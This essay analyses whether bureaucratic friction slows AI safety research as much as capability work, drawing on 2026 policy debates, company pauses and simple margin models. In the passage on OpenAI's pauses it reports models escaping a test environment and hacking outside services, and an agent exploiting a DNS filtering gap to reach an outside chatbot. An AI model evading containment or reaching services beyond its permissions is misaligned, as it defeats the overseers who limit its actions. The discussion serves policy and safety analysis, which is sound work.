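# Does bureaucratic friction slow AI safety work as much as capability work?

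## The question and why it arises

Bureaucratic friction is the delay caused by an institution's ordinary rules and procedures, such as background checks on new staff, competitive bidding for contracts, chains of approval, and limits on who may read what. Nobody aims the delay at a particular risk. Some people who fear that artificial intelligence is advancing too fast welcome it, because they expect that a government in charge of the work would move more slowly than private companies do, and they think the slower pace would improve safety.

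The argument is that governments are slow, so a government that controlled the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, would build them slowly. Dangerous systems would then arrive later and, on this view, the later they arrive, the safer everyone is.

The first three steps concern only the building of more powerful systems, but the fourth also depends on safety research. Extra time protects people only if researchers use it to learn how powerful systems behave and how to control them, and those researchers would need approvals from the same government. If an office delays both the builders and the testers by a year, the dangerous system and the means of handling it both come a year late. So the argument needs a further premise, that friction slows the building of AI systems more than it slows the work of testing, understanding and correcting them.

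### Capability work and safety work

Capability work is the research, engineering and computing that make AI systems able to do more. Its biggest task is a large training run. Engineers gather an enormous amount of text, code and images, then use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights until it predicts the data well. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Some chips fail during the run, so staff monitor it and restart it when necessary. Further rounds of training enable the model to hold a conversation, write software or carry out a long task alone.

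Safety work consists of testing what AI systems can and will do (evaluation), understanding how they work inside (interpretability), and making them act as intended (alignment research). In a typical evaluation, the developer lets testers use a model before its public release, and they try to elicit dangerous behaviour, for instance by asking it to break into a mock computer network. In an interpretability experiment, a researcher feeds a model many prompts, records its internal activity, looks for a pattern that accompanies some behaviour such as lying, and then suppresses the pattern to see whether the behaviour stops.

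| | Large training run | Pre-release test | Interpretability experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hundreds of engineers and researchers | A small team, with specialists in fields such as biology or hacking | A handful of researchers, sometimes one |
| Computing | Tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months | Enough to run the model many times | Modest by comparison |
| Model access | The developer's own model | An unreleased model, ideally with its safeguards off | The weights themselves |
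| Permission | Budget approval; under state control, perhaps a licence | The developer's consent; clearance to see secrets where a test touches on weapons | Leave to handle the weights, and an allotment of computing time |

Some work is both safety and capability work. Training a model on people's judgments of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. But most tasks are mainly one or the other, and their needs differ enough for a single rule to slow them unequally. Adding a month to every application for computing delays a training run by one month, while an interpretability team that designs each experiment around the last result may have to wait the extra month repeatedly. Slow building permits for data centres have the opposite effect, since they delay the training run and hardly affect the interpretability team.

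### Forms of state control

State control means any arrangement where a government directs frontier AI development, from binding orders to private firms through to public ownership. Orders are the quickest to impose, and the US government came close to this kind of control in early 2026. According to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, the Pentagon had accepted limits set by the AI company Anthropic on the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, then asked for unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, called a power play aimed at destroying it. Both steps used the government's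 power as a customer to put heavy pressure on Anthropic, though neither told it what to build.

Owning shares gives a government another way to influence a company. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that by April the US government had become the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials.

*Soft Nationalization*, a forecast by Deric Cheng and co-authors, predicts that the US government is more likely to gradually increase its control over AI companies, without full ownership, than to seize them outright. They call this soft nationalization. The government might first require companies to report large training runs, then require approval before each one, then license development altogether. It might also station a permanent official inside the companies and eventually appoint their executives.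 Cheng and the co-authors thought full consolidation impractical because private investors had put more than a trillion dollars into an industry with tens of thousands of participants. They also expected that the government would not choose to slow frontier development unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same. If they are right, the government will try to remove any delays that its control causes.

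The most extreme option is a single merged project. The fullest analysis of it is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Davidson and Hadshar call development centralised only when one project does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Rules that screen private training runs do not count, however strict. One reader objected that very strict rules also amount to centralisation, since a central authority decides who may train what.

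The form of government control affects where friction arises. Under an order or a licence, researchers stay on a private payroll, and delays occur where an official's approval is required. In a merged federal project, government rules on hiring, purchasing and secrecy could affect the daily work of safety staff as much as that of capability staff.

US policy did not move steadily toward any of these arrangements. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the document leaves auditing to each company's own board, and no government body has the power to demand reports or punish a breach.

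### Whom the delay would hit

Pooling the West's computing in one project would, on its own, speed up the work, but Davidson and Hadshar listed several things that could slow it down. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects might produce fewer new ideas. A merger might also provoke China into holding the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced chips. They left the net effect on speed open. Speed mattered to them here because it might give the United States a large enough lead over China to stop and take care at the critical moment, so they counted bureaucracy as a disadvantage. They thought centralisation was probably bad on balance, but mainly because it would concentrate power.

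In the discussion beneath the note, John Wentworth argued that centralisation "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress" and that Davidson and Hadshar had missed this, the most important consideration. Davidson took this to mean that slower progress would buy time to solve alignment. He called the position reasonable but disagreed. He does not favour bureaucracy that slows things down and lowers competence "in a non-targeted way", since reducing the risk will take competent work on the right priorities. Wentworth's claim covers only capability work, but Davidson's reply implies that such bureaucracy would hamper safety work too.

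Readers then argued over precedents. One asked whether central control had slowed the US nuclear programme. The reply was that the Manhattan Project had sped work up, since it started from almost nothing, but that nuclear fusion was a case of slowing. Fusion researchers ran many projects in the 1960s and learned quickly, then progress slowed for decades after money was concentrated on one reactor design, the tokamak. Others doubted that this concentration caused the slowdown. Better magnets and electronics came late, and the difficulty of the problem may have led researchers to pool their funds in the first place. Even if concentration was the cause, the damage came from a large bet on one design, not from paperwork. A similar bet could harm safety research at least as much, because its specialists disagree about which approach will work.

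*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses invented scenes to argue that friction can harm safety work more than capability work. In one, a small team applies to an imaginary federal agency for computing to run a harmless interpretability experiment, and the agency refuses again without giving a reason. Meanwhile, large AI companies and arms makers get huge training runs approved through web forms that are mostly filled in already. The agency exists to reduce the danger from AI, but its procedures suit the applicants that officials already know. In another scene, a member of a safety team suspects that a new model has unexplored capabilities. Her manager orders her to work only on a small loss of accuracy in recognising faces, because an outdated rule blocks the launch until someone fixes the problem.

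Such scenes show how a rule could misfire, but not how often this happens. The essay's real-life comparison is US environmental law. It says exemptions in that law speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable projects.

A merger could also weaken safety work without adding bureaucracy. Davidson and Hadshar note that rival companies have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research, if only to look responsible, and that these reasons disappear when the companies merge. A reader replied that companies had shared little safety research that was useful in their products, so the loss might be small.

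Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, written from outside the safety movement, disputes the last step of the inference, from slower progress to more care. It argues that advocates of slowing down cannot name any mechanism by which going slower would bring more care, apart from one plan to wait for breakthroughs in human intelligence enhancement. That goes too far, because extra months would let researchers finish interpretability and testing projects already under way. But this benefit depends on those projects continuing to move. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* defends slowing down with a specific target in mind, a machine that might seize control of the world and that people could decline to build, whereas procurement rules have no such target.

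Others deny that the state would be slower at all. The forum discussion *Should we nationalize AI development?* includes the argument that merging the companies would produce more capable systems, and that the US government can outspend even Google's parent company, Alphabet. A respondent pointed out that this spending advantage shrinks as Google's research budget grows. The same respondent thought that government cared much less than the leading companies about the risk of extinction from AI, and knew much less about it. If the argument about scale and this view of government are both right, nationalization would bring dangerous systems sooner, under the control of people less prepared to handle them, instead of slowing development as hoped.

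*National Security Case for AI* (2024), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, also argues for public involvement as a way to get ahead. Its first reason is competition with China, and it cites the federal government's record of technical breakthroughs. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, found the claim about innovation too broad and asked for a fuller argument that the industry would move faster with government involved. The request is fair because the Manhattan Project had no private industry to displace, whereas a takeover of AI would begin by reorganising an industry that already moves quickly.

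### The public argument of 2026

During 2026 the argument moved well beyond specialist forums. Adam Thierer, who opposes the proposals, surveyed them in June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own a 50 percent stake in large AI companies, and senior officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. Thierer calls such stakes "soft" nationalization, though Cheng uses the phrase differently. Owning shares need not give officials any say over research, but Thierer believes that control would follow. Support crossed party lines, and in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick mocked Republicans for embracing federal ownership after years of calling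 Democrats socialists.

The advocates of public ownership argued mostly from distrust of the present owners. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argued that both companies began with promises to serve humanity and then gave in to market incentives. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argued that the owners should receive nothing and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

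The opponents emphasized how slow government is. The industry group NetChoice wrote that Washington "moves at the pace of an entrenched committee" and would stall progress when the country could least afford it. Tyler Cowen, in a March column for The Free Press, warned that America's enemies would not slow down even if its government did. Anyone who wants AI to slow down can accept NetChoice's description and welcome the delay. James Erwin's earlier article in The Hill is harder for them to welcome, because Erwin expected government control to delay breakthroughs and also to make harm to the public more likely, through "bureaucratic mismanagement".

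These claims concern the pace of AI development as a whole. No study compares the delays to capability work and safety work under the same rules. A direct comparison would need records of when each team asked for staff, chips or access to a model, and when it got them. Davidson and Hadshar complained in 2024 that even the broader question of merging the projects had received too little analysis. For now, an answer has to rely on how particular rules delay particular tasks, and on the partial record of governments that have paid for safety research or tested models themselves.

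## Delay chosen for safety and delay nobody chose

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wanted industry and governments to have the option of slowing development to gain time to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. In a deliberate slowdown like this, people choose the delay to reduce risk, aim it at particular work, and have something to do in the time gained. A slow hiring office also delays AI development, but it differs from a deliberate slowdown in which work it delays, when the delay happens, whether anyone can end it, and whether anyone has a use for the time.

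A company that postpones a training run can keep its safety teams working, but a government purchasing rule applies to everyone who buys chips, including safety teams.

People who deliberately delay AI development can choose when to do it. The best time is probably when a model is close to some dangerous ability, because researchers then have a relevant system to study and can still act on what they find. Background checks take the same amount of time whether or not a model is close to that point.

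Whoever imposes a deliberate pause can end it once the reason for it has gone, or extend it if tests turn out badly. Friction usually comes from many offices and laws at once, and no single official can suspend them all. People who distrust the companies may like this, since a firm under commercial pressure could lift its own pause too soon. But it also makes it hard for a safety team with an alarming result to get an urgent exemption.

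How a delay is used matters most. Staff can use a deliberate pause to fix a security hole or finish a set of tests, but an engineer waiting eight months for a clearance does neither.

### The order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the theory behind deliberate slowing in a 2002 paper on existential risks, the threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from ever being developed. But he thought governments and funders could still influence which technologies came first, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development.

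*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. It distinguishes three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology itself less risky, as when a DNA synthesis machine screens orders for the genes of known pathogens. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the harm but leave the danger as it is. Substitutes provide a similar benefit at lower risk, as wind power does in place of coal. To apply the principle, someone must recognise in advance which technologies matter and be able to change their relative timing.

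On this view, a delay has no value in itself. It helps if a protective technology gets ahead of a dangerous one in the meantime. Bureaucratic friction could cause that only by luck, because nobody directs it at either technology.

AI does not fit the scheme well. A vaccine researcher can work on a weakened virus, but a method for detecting deception in an AI model has to be tested on models that can deceive skilfully. Because the protective knowledge comes partly from the dangerous technology, delaying the technology may also delay the knowledge.

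### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's first halt came after its models escaped a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described a second concern, early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability.

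OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The company said staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend the monitoring. Two weeks later the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

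The second halt began on 20 September. The fullest account is *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 北京商报. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, was looking up information inside a closed environment. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot outside. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

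OpenAI responded by stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models, while ChatGPT and the public API kept running. Engineers blocked the route at two layers. The company abandoned the training run where the incident occurred and planned a new one with more alignment work. Training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by then OpenAI had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training.

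Both halts were deliberate. The company chose which work to stop, decided how to use the time, and restarted when it judged the repairs sufficient. The halts were also reactions to accidents, and most of the time went into containing models rather than understanding or aligning them. The September halt was less selective than the August one because it stopped evaluation, which is safety work, as well as training.

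Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, though no accident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive argued for slowing down enough to proceed safely but rejected a full stop, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the time was mainly for improving alignment and the security of the model's weights. Other research and development continued.

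Commenters under that post disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One suspected that the company had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim on this scale would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward. A third pointed to a bigger sacrifice in Amodei's essay, moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. That changes the relative pace of the two kinds of work even if the schedule stays the same.

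As an experiment, Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can still use older models for that research, and the commitment doesn't stop safety researchers from working with the new one. Amodei wants to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps build a stronger successor. The commitment doesn't require anyone to complete a test before the wait ends.

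### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how these steps would change when dangerous systems arrive. It uses a model of AI takeoff, the period when AI systems automate more and more AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. The analysts add a restriction to the model and see how far later milestones move.

The six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The modellers assumed that Anthropic's research and development would continue during the delay. Researchers would still improve their methods with existing models, and the January run could use those improvements, so most of the 42 days would not be lost. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. It depends on the group's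 assumptions about how AI speeds up research, which nobody can yet check against an observed delay.

A wait repeated for every new model has a much larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's model with superintelligence (ASI, or AI far beyond human ability) as the milestone.

| Wait before each new model may assist capability research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
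|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | about 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | about 3.5 to 5 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |
| Estimate by | Lifland | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |

The figures assume that the company applies the wait throughout takeoff, and Lifland's are medians across a wide range of possible outcomes. The delays grow with each milestone because the wait applies again to each new model. They stay fairly small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but that his current proposals fall well short of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day offer so inadequate that it left him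 nearly speechless.

Even a few weeks of delay could matter on the timetable in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to become able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The safety margin is the time between finishing the safety work a dangerous capability calls for and the arrival of that capability. These estimates cover only when the capability arrives, not what Anthropic's security and alignment staff achieve before January. If the staff finish better protection for the weights in those six weeks, it will be in place before the new model exists instead of afterwards. That order is better even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would.

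In the modelling, a delay that recurs at every step holds back capability work more than a single long one, and bureaucratic friction recurs at every step. A government approval process that added two weeks to each use of a new model might therefore slow AI more than Anthropic's pretraining delay did, even if nobody intended it to. Whether this made anyone safer would depend on whether safety researchers had to go through the same process.

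### Does safety research need the newest models?

The best-known objection to pausing AI development is that it would damage safety research itself, and this applies even to a carefully planned pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nora Belrose, who led interpretability work at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, made the objection that September in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum.

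She argues that engineers make complicated systems work by building a version, seeing where it goes wrong, and correcting it. Alignment researchers need the same feedback, and the most relevant feedback comes from models that resemble the ones they worry about. A pause leaves them with older models, so they may spend months perfecting methods that fail on the next generation.

To support this, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she regarded as a preview of research during a pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They produced theory, philosophical argument and a few toy experiments, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leading theoretical group, came to consider its own efforts a failure. The comparison is suggestive but weak evidence, because the field was also tiny and short of money at the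 time.

She also expected chips and better methods to accumulate during a pause, so capabilities might jump when it ended. She thought development might go underground or move to countries with looser rules.

Supporters of a pause answered that researchers had barely begun to understand existing models, so a lack of newer ones was not limiting them. They said a pause that ended in a dangerous rush would have failed, because a successful one would last until someone knew how to control the more powerful systems. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

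Belrose's central claim has held up well. OpenAI discovered the gap in its DNS filtering because a new model exploited it during training, and testers using only older models might have missed it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory testing period and argues that more capable models have problems that are harder to find in short tests, including some that emerge when many agents work together or a task lasts a long time.

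Her historical comparison is out of date, because a pause in late 2026 would not put researchers back where they were before GPT-3. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and a guess that AI accounts for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Models that can speed up AI research that much give safety researchers plenty to study and can help with the research.

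The companies have also found delays that avoid much of Belrose's objection, which was to a ban on training that would prevent the next model from existing. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts what staff do with a finished model, so safety researchers can examine it from the first day. Her argument still applies to the six-week pretraining delay, which makes safety researchers wait longer for the next model, and to OpenAI's September halt, in which they lost 11 days of evaluations on the newest models. These losses are small. Safety researchers would lose much more in a pause of several years, though they would have far longer to work on the models they already had.

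Her warning about a jump after the pause still applies. The proposed testing period would let training continue, partly because better methods would accumulate unused if it stopped. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic's pretraining delay also implies the company would recover most of the lost time.

Any country or company that pauses alone still risks displacement. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland acknowledges the problem but still wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard for an international agreement. He would have it resume only if China insists on racing, and then as slowly as it safely can.

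### When a safety review becomes routine

Some delays are deliberate at first and turn into friction. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors, and would let an agency extend the wait. The proposal by annawang sets out a procedure for a similar rule. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and for a fixed number of calendar days could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

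If a fixed testing period lasted 10 days, testers would probably use all of it. If the period rose to 90 days and better tools later cut the testing to 20, the other 70 days would only slow the company down. Officials would have little reason to shorten the period, since the public would blame them for an early release that went wrong but would hardly notice a wasted month. A fixed period can also be too short. Testers might find something alarming on day 89, and the developer could still be allowed to use the model freely on day 91.

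The alternative is to end the wait when the developer meets a condition, such as passing a set of tests. This keeps the delay tied to its purpose, but someone must judge whether the developer has passed. Lifland thinks disputes over this are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. Amodei wants the government to follow a well-defined administrative process when it blocks a model, so that officials cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret. Such a process would probably involve written reasons, deadlines and appeals, which protect companies from abuse but are also the kind of procedure that makes government slow.

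Small differences in wording can determine whether a wait delays safety work. Anthropic's commitment forbids only research meant to make future models more capable, while annawang's rule forbids everything except safety testing. An alignment researcher who wanted the new model to write the code for an experiment could use it immediately under Anthropic's wording but would probably have to wait under annawang's.

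In August, many OpenAI projects had to stay paused until engineers moved them to more secure computing environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The requirement had a clear safety purpose, but safety projects also had to wait to be moved. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work. If it had prioritized projects by commercial value, the same rule might have delayed safety research the longest.

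## When delay widens the safety margin and when it does not

Suppose one office delays both capability work and safety work. Whether the delay helps depends on how many years it adds to each, and a small model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. In it, a dangerous capability arrives after T_C years, and the safety work that this capability calls for takes T_S years from the same starting day. The safety margin, M, is the difference:

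M = T_C − T_S

If the capability arrives after four years and the safety work takes five, the margin is −1 year, meaning the capability exists for a year before anyone knows how to handle it.

Friction lengthens both times. Let f_C be the factor by which it stretches capability work and f_S the factor for safety work, so that 1 means no delay and 1.5 means that everything takes half as long again. The margin becomes

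M′ = f_C × T_C − f_S × T_S

Under uniform drag the two factors are the same number, f, so the new margin is f × M. Because f is positive, the margin keeps its sign. If f is 1.5, safety researchers who would have finished a year late finish 18 months late, and a one-year lead also grows to 18 months.

The same is true when nobody knows the values of T_C and T_S. Someone who gives safety work a 40 percent chance of finishing first should still give it 40 percent after uniform drag, because the two events keep their order in every possible future. The delay does postpone the danger, from year 4 to year 6 in the example, and two more years of ordinary life are worth having.

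The margin improves when M′ is greater than M, which rearranges to

(f_C − 1) × T_C > (f_S − 1) × T_S

Friction widens the safety margin only if it adds more years to capability work than to safety work. If safety work already takes longer, slowing both by the same percentage adds more years to safety work. Friction is therefore most harmful when safety is behind, which is the situation that worries people most.

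| Friction | Capability arrives | Safety work finishes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 4 | year 5 | −1 |
| Both stretched by 1.5 | year 6 | year 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Capability alone stretched by 1.5 | year 6 | year 5 | +1 |
| Capability stretched by 1.2, safety by 1.5 | year 4.8 | year 7.5 | −2.7 |

John Wentworth expects centralisation to slow capabilities massively, but that would help only if the outcome resembles the third row. If friction makes safety work take 50 percent longer, capability work has to take more than 62.5 percent longer for the margin to be better than it would be without friction, and more than 87.5 percent longer for safety work to finish first.

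### Counting approvals

An approval adds a fixed delay, not one proportional to the project's length. An office that takes three months to read an application takes that long whether the project lasts a week or a year, so the total delay depends on how often a team has to apply.

Suppose the safety work consists of eight projects, one after another, and each needs a three-month approval. That adds two years. The capability work consists of three large training runs, each of which needs a longer approval of four months, but this adds only one year in total. Without the approvals, the capability would arrive in year 4 and the safety work would finish in year 5. With them, the capability arrives in year 5 and the safety work finishes in year 7, so the margin falls from −1 to −2 years.

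If the office accepts a single application for all eight safety projects, the safety team waits three months in total. It finishes after five and a quarter years, the capability still arrives in year 5, and the margin is −0.25, better than with no office at all. The officials read no faster than before. They only changed what counts as one project. (Three and four months are round numbers; the recorded delays in government contracting, discussed later, give a better idea of real ones.)

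A team can cover all eight projects in a single application only if it knows at the start what they will be, or if the office will approve a general line of research. A team that tests many models for the same dangerous skill could list its tests in advance, but an interpretability team that picks each experiment after seeing the last result would need the general approval.

### Serial and parallel research

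Parallel work can be divided among people working at the same time. In serial work, each step depends on the result of the one before, so adding staff does little to shorten it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this distinction central to the timing of AI safety in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was arguing against researchers who justify work that advances capabilities by saying it advances alignment even more.

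Soares imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal even if the world gets all 900 person-years of parallel research in exchange, because nobody can finish the 25-year pieces in 24 years.

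By his numbers, the same friction can also affect safety projects very differently. A 5 percent delay to the serial pieces pushes their completion from 25 years to 26.25, which is too late. The parallel pieces could take 25 years instead of the planned five and still be ready.

Soares thinks the most serial work is work that needs a theory of minds or the right concepts for thinking about them. Observing how current systems behave is more parallel, since many people can do it at once. Theoretical work is somewhat protected from bureaucracy because it needs few chips and no access to a model's weights, so officials have little to approve. Friction would do the most damage to research that is serial and also needs permission at every step, such as interpretability experiments on a frontier model.

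Readers of the note asked whether capability work also includes steps that must be done in sequence. One guessed that Soares would say few such steps remain, because developers can reach AGI with roughly the methods they already use. In that case, a company could seek approval for many experiments at once and lose little time. Large training runs are harder to do in parallel because each builds on lessons from the last, so requiring approval before each run would delay the whole sequence.

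Another reader objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody could say even in principle what solving it involved. Someone else doubted that a complete theory is necessary, suggesting that rough methods might be good enough for each generation of AI and that each aligned generation could help develop methods for the next, as long as the methods stay ahead.

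If that is right, each generation of models has its own safety margin, and there is much less time to use it. When new models come out six months apart, two consecutive three-month approvals take up the whole interval.

If Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is right, only a year or two remains, and slow hiring will not stretch that to 26 years. Alignment work that really does take people 25 years would then be finished in time only if there is a very long deliberate halt or if AI does the work faster. The/second possibility looks more likely than it did in 2022. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026, with formal versions of many of the proofs. Theory was Soares's main example of work that nobody can hurry. But his argument depends on finding the right concepts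 for thinking about minds, which is harder to specify as a task than proving a stated theorem.

### Rivals, outside researchers and the wait for a relevant model

In the simple model, only one project is building the dangerous system, all safety work takes place inside that project, and the work can start at any time. Dropping these assumptions one at a time changes the results a good deal. The table still uses the starting values of four and five years.

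| Assumption | Margin if capability work alone takes 1.5 times as long | Margin if the project's capability and safety work both take 1.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | +1 | −1.5 |
| A foreign rival reaches the capability in year 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Outside researchers do three of the five years of safety work | +1 | 0 |
| The last two years of safety work need a model that arrives in year 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

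With a rival, the date that matters is when either project first reaches the capability. The slowed project would have reached it in year 6, but the rival gets there in year 5, so the two-year delay gains only one year. Slowing capability work can never gain more time than the rival is behind, which by Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China would usually be a year or less. The time lost by slowing safety work has no such limit. Friction that slows both equally didn't change which finished first when there was no rival, but with one it counts against safety.

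A rival that learns by copying the leader would slow down when the leader does, so the leader could delay longer before the rival catches up. But the finished safety work may not help if the rival never adopts it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers responded when new security restrictions on 7 August made its Astra model harder to use. In the reinforcement learning work it analysed, computing on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, and total use hardly changed. A rule can slow work on one model sharply and the company's research as a whole only a little, so the delay to any single project is a poor estimate of f_C.

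Safety research outside the state project helps because government procedures don't slow it. In the table, friction stretches only the safety work done inside the project, from two years to three, and the total becomes six. Universities and non-profit groups could do much of the theory and a good deal of testing on public models. They could do less if the government classified the methods and models they wanted to study.

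The last row covers safety work that has to wait for models close to the frontier, which Nora Belrose raised as an argument against a pause. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) also allows for safety work that can begin only at a certain level of capability. A reader of Soares's note gave a small example from image recognition, where people cannot make sense of the patterns inside a shallow network trained on handwritten digits but can interpret most of the patterns inside a deeper network trained on a large collection of photographs.

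Suppose, then, that the five years of safety work consist of three years of preparation followed by two years of tests on a model nearly as capable as the dangerous one. Without friction, the test model arrives in year 3, just as the preparation ends. If friction makes all capability work take 50% longer, the test model arrives in year 4.5 and the dangerous one in year 6 instead of year 4. Safety researchers wait 18 months to begin their tests and finish in year 6.5 instead of year 5. The two-year delay therefore shortens the gap between the dangerous model's arrival and the end of safety work by only six months.

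If the same two years of delay fell entirely between the test model and the dangerous one, the researchers could start on time and finish a year early. A deliberate slowdown can be timed to fall in that gap, but much of the delay from ordinary friction comes while safety researchers are still waiting for something to study.

### Published models of safety and growth

Cotton-Barratt considers effort rather than dates, plotting how much safety is necessary at each level of capability. For some problems the curve flattens once somebody finds a solution, as with error-correcting codes, which correct errors in noisy signals with a small ongoing overhead. For others the curve keeps rising. His example is computer security, where each new layer of technology gives attackers new openings. Many problems combine both patterns.

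He measures both quantities in a common unit, such as researcher-months, and calls their ratio the safety tax. A 10 percent tax means ten researcher-months of safety work for every hundred of capability work. He guesses that the most important factor is how high the tax has to go at its peak, followed by how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts, and how much tax remains in the long run.

Friction counts as waste in this scheme. If procedures stretch both kinds of work by the same factor, a 10 percent tax still yields a tenth as much safety work as capability work. If they stretch capability work by a factor of 1.2 and safety work by 1.5, as in the worst case above, ten researcher-months of safety work accomplish what fewer than seven did before, and a hundred months of capability work accomplish what 83 did. The effective tax drops to 8 percent. A government could therefore announce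 a generous share for safety and lose a fifth of it, relative to capability work, to procedures, without any visible change in the budget.

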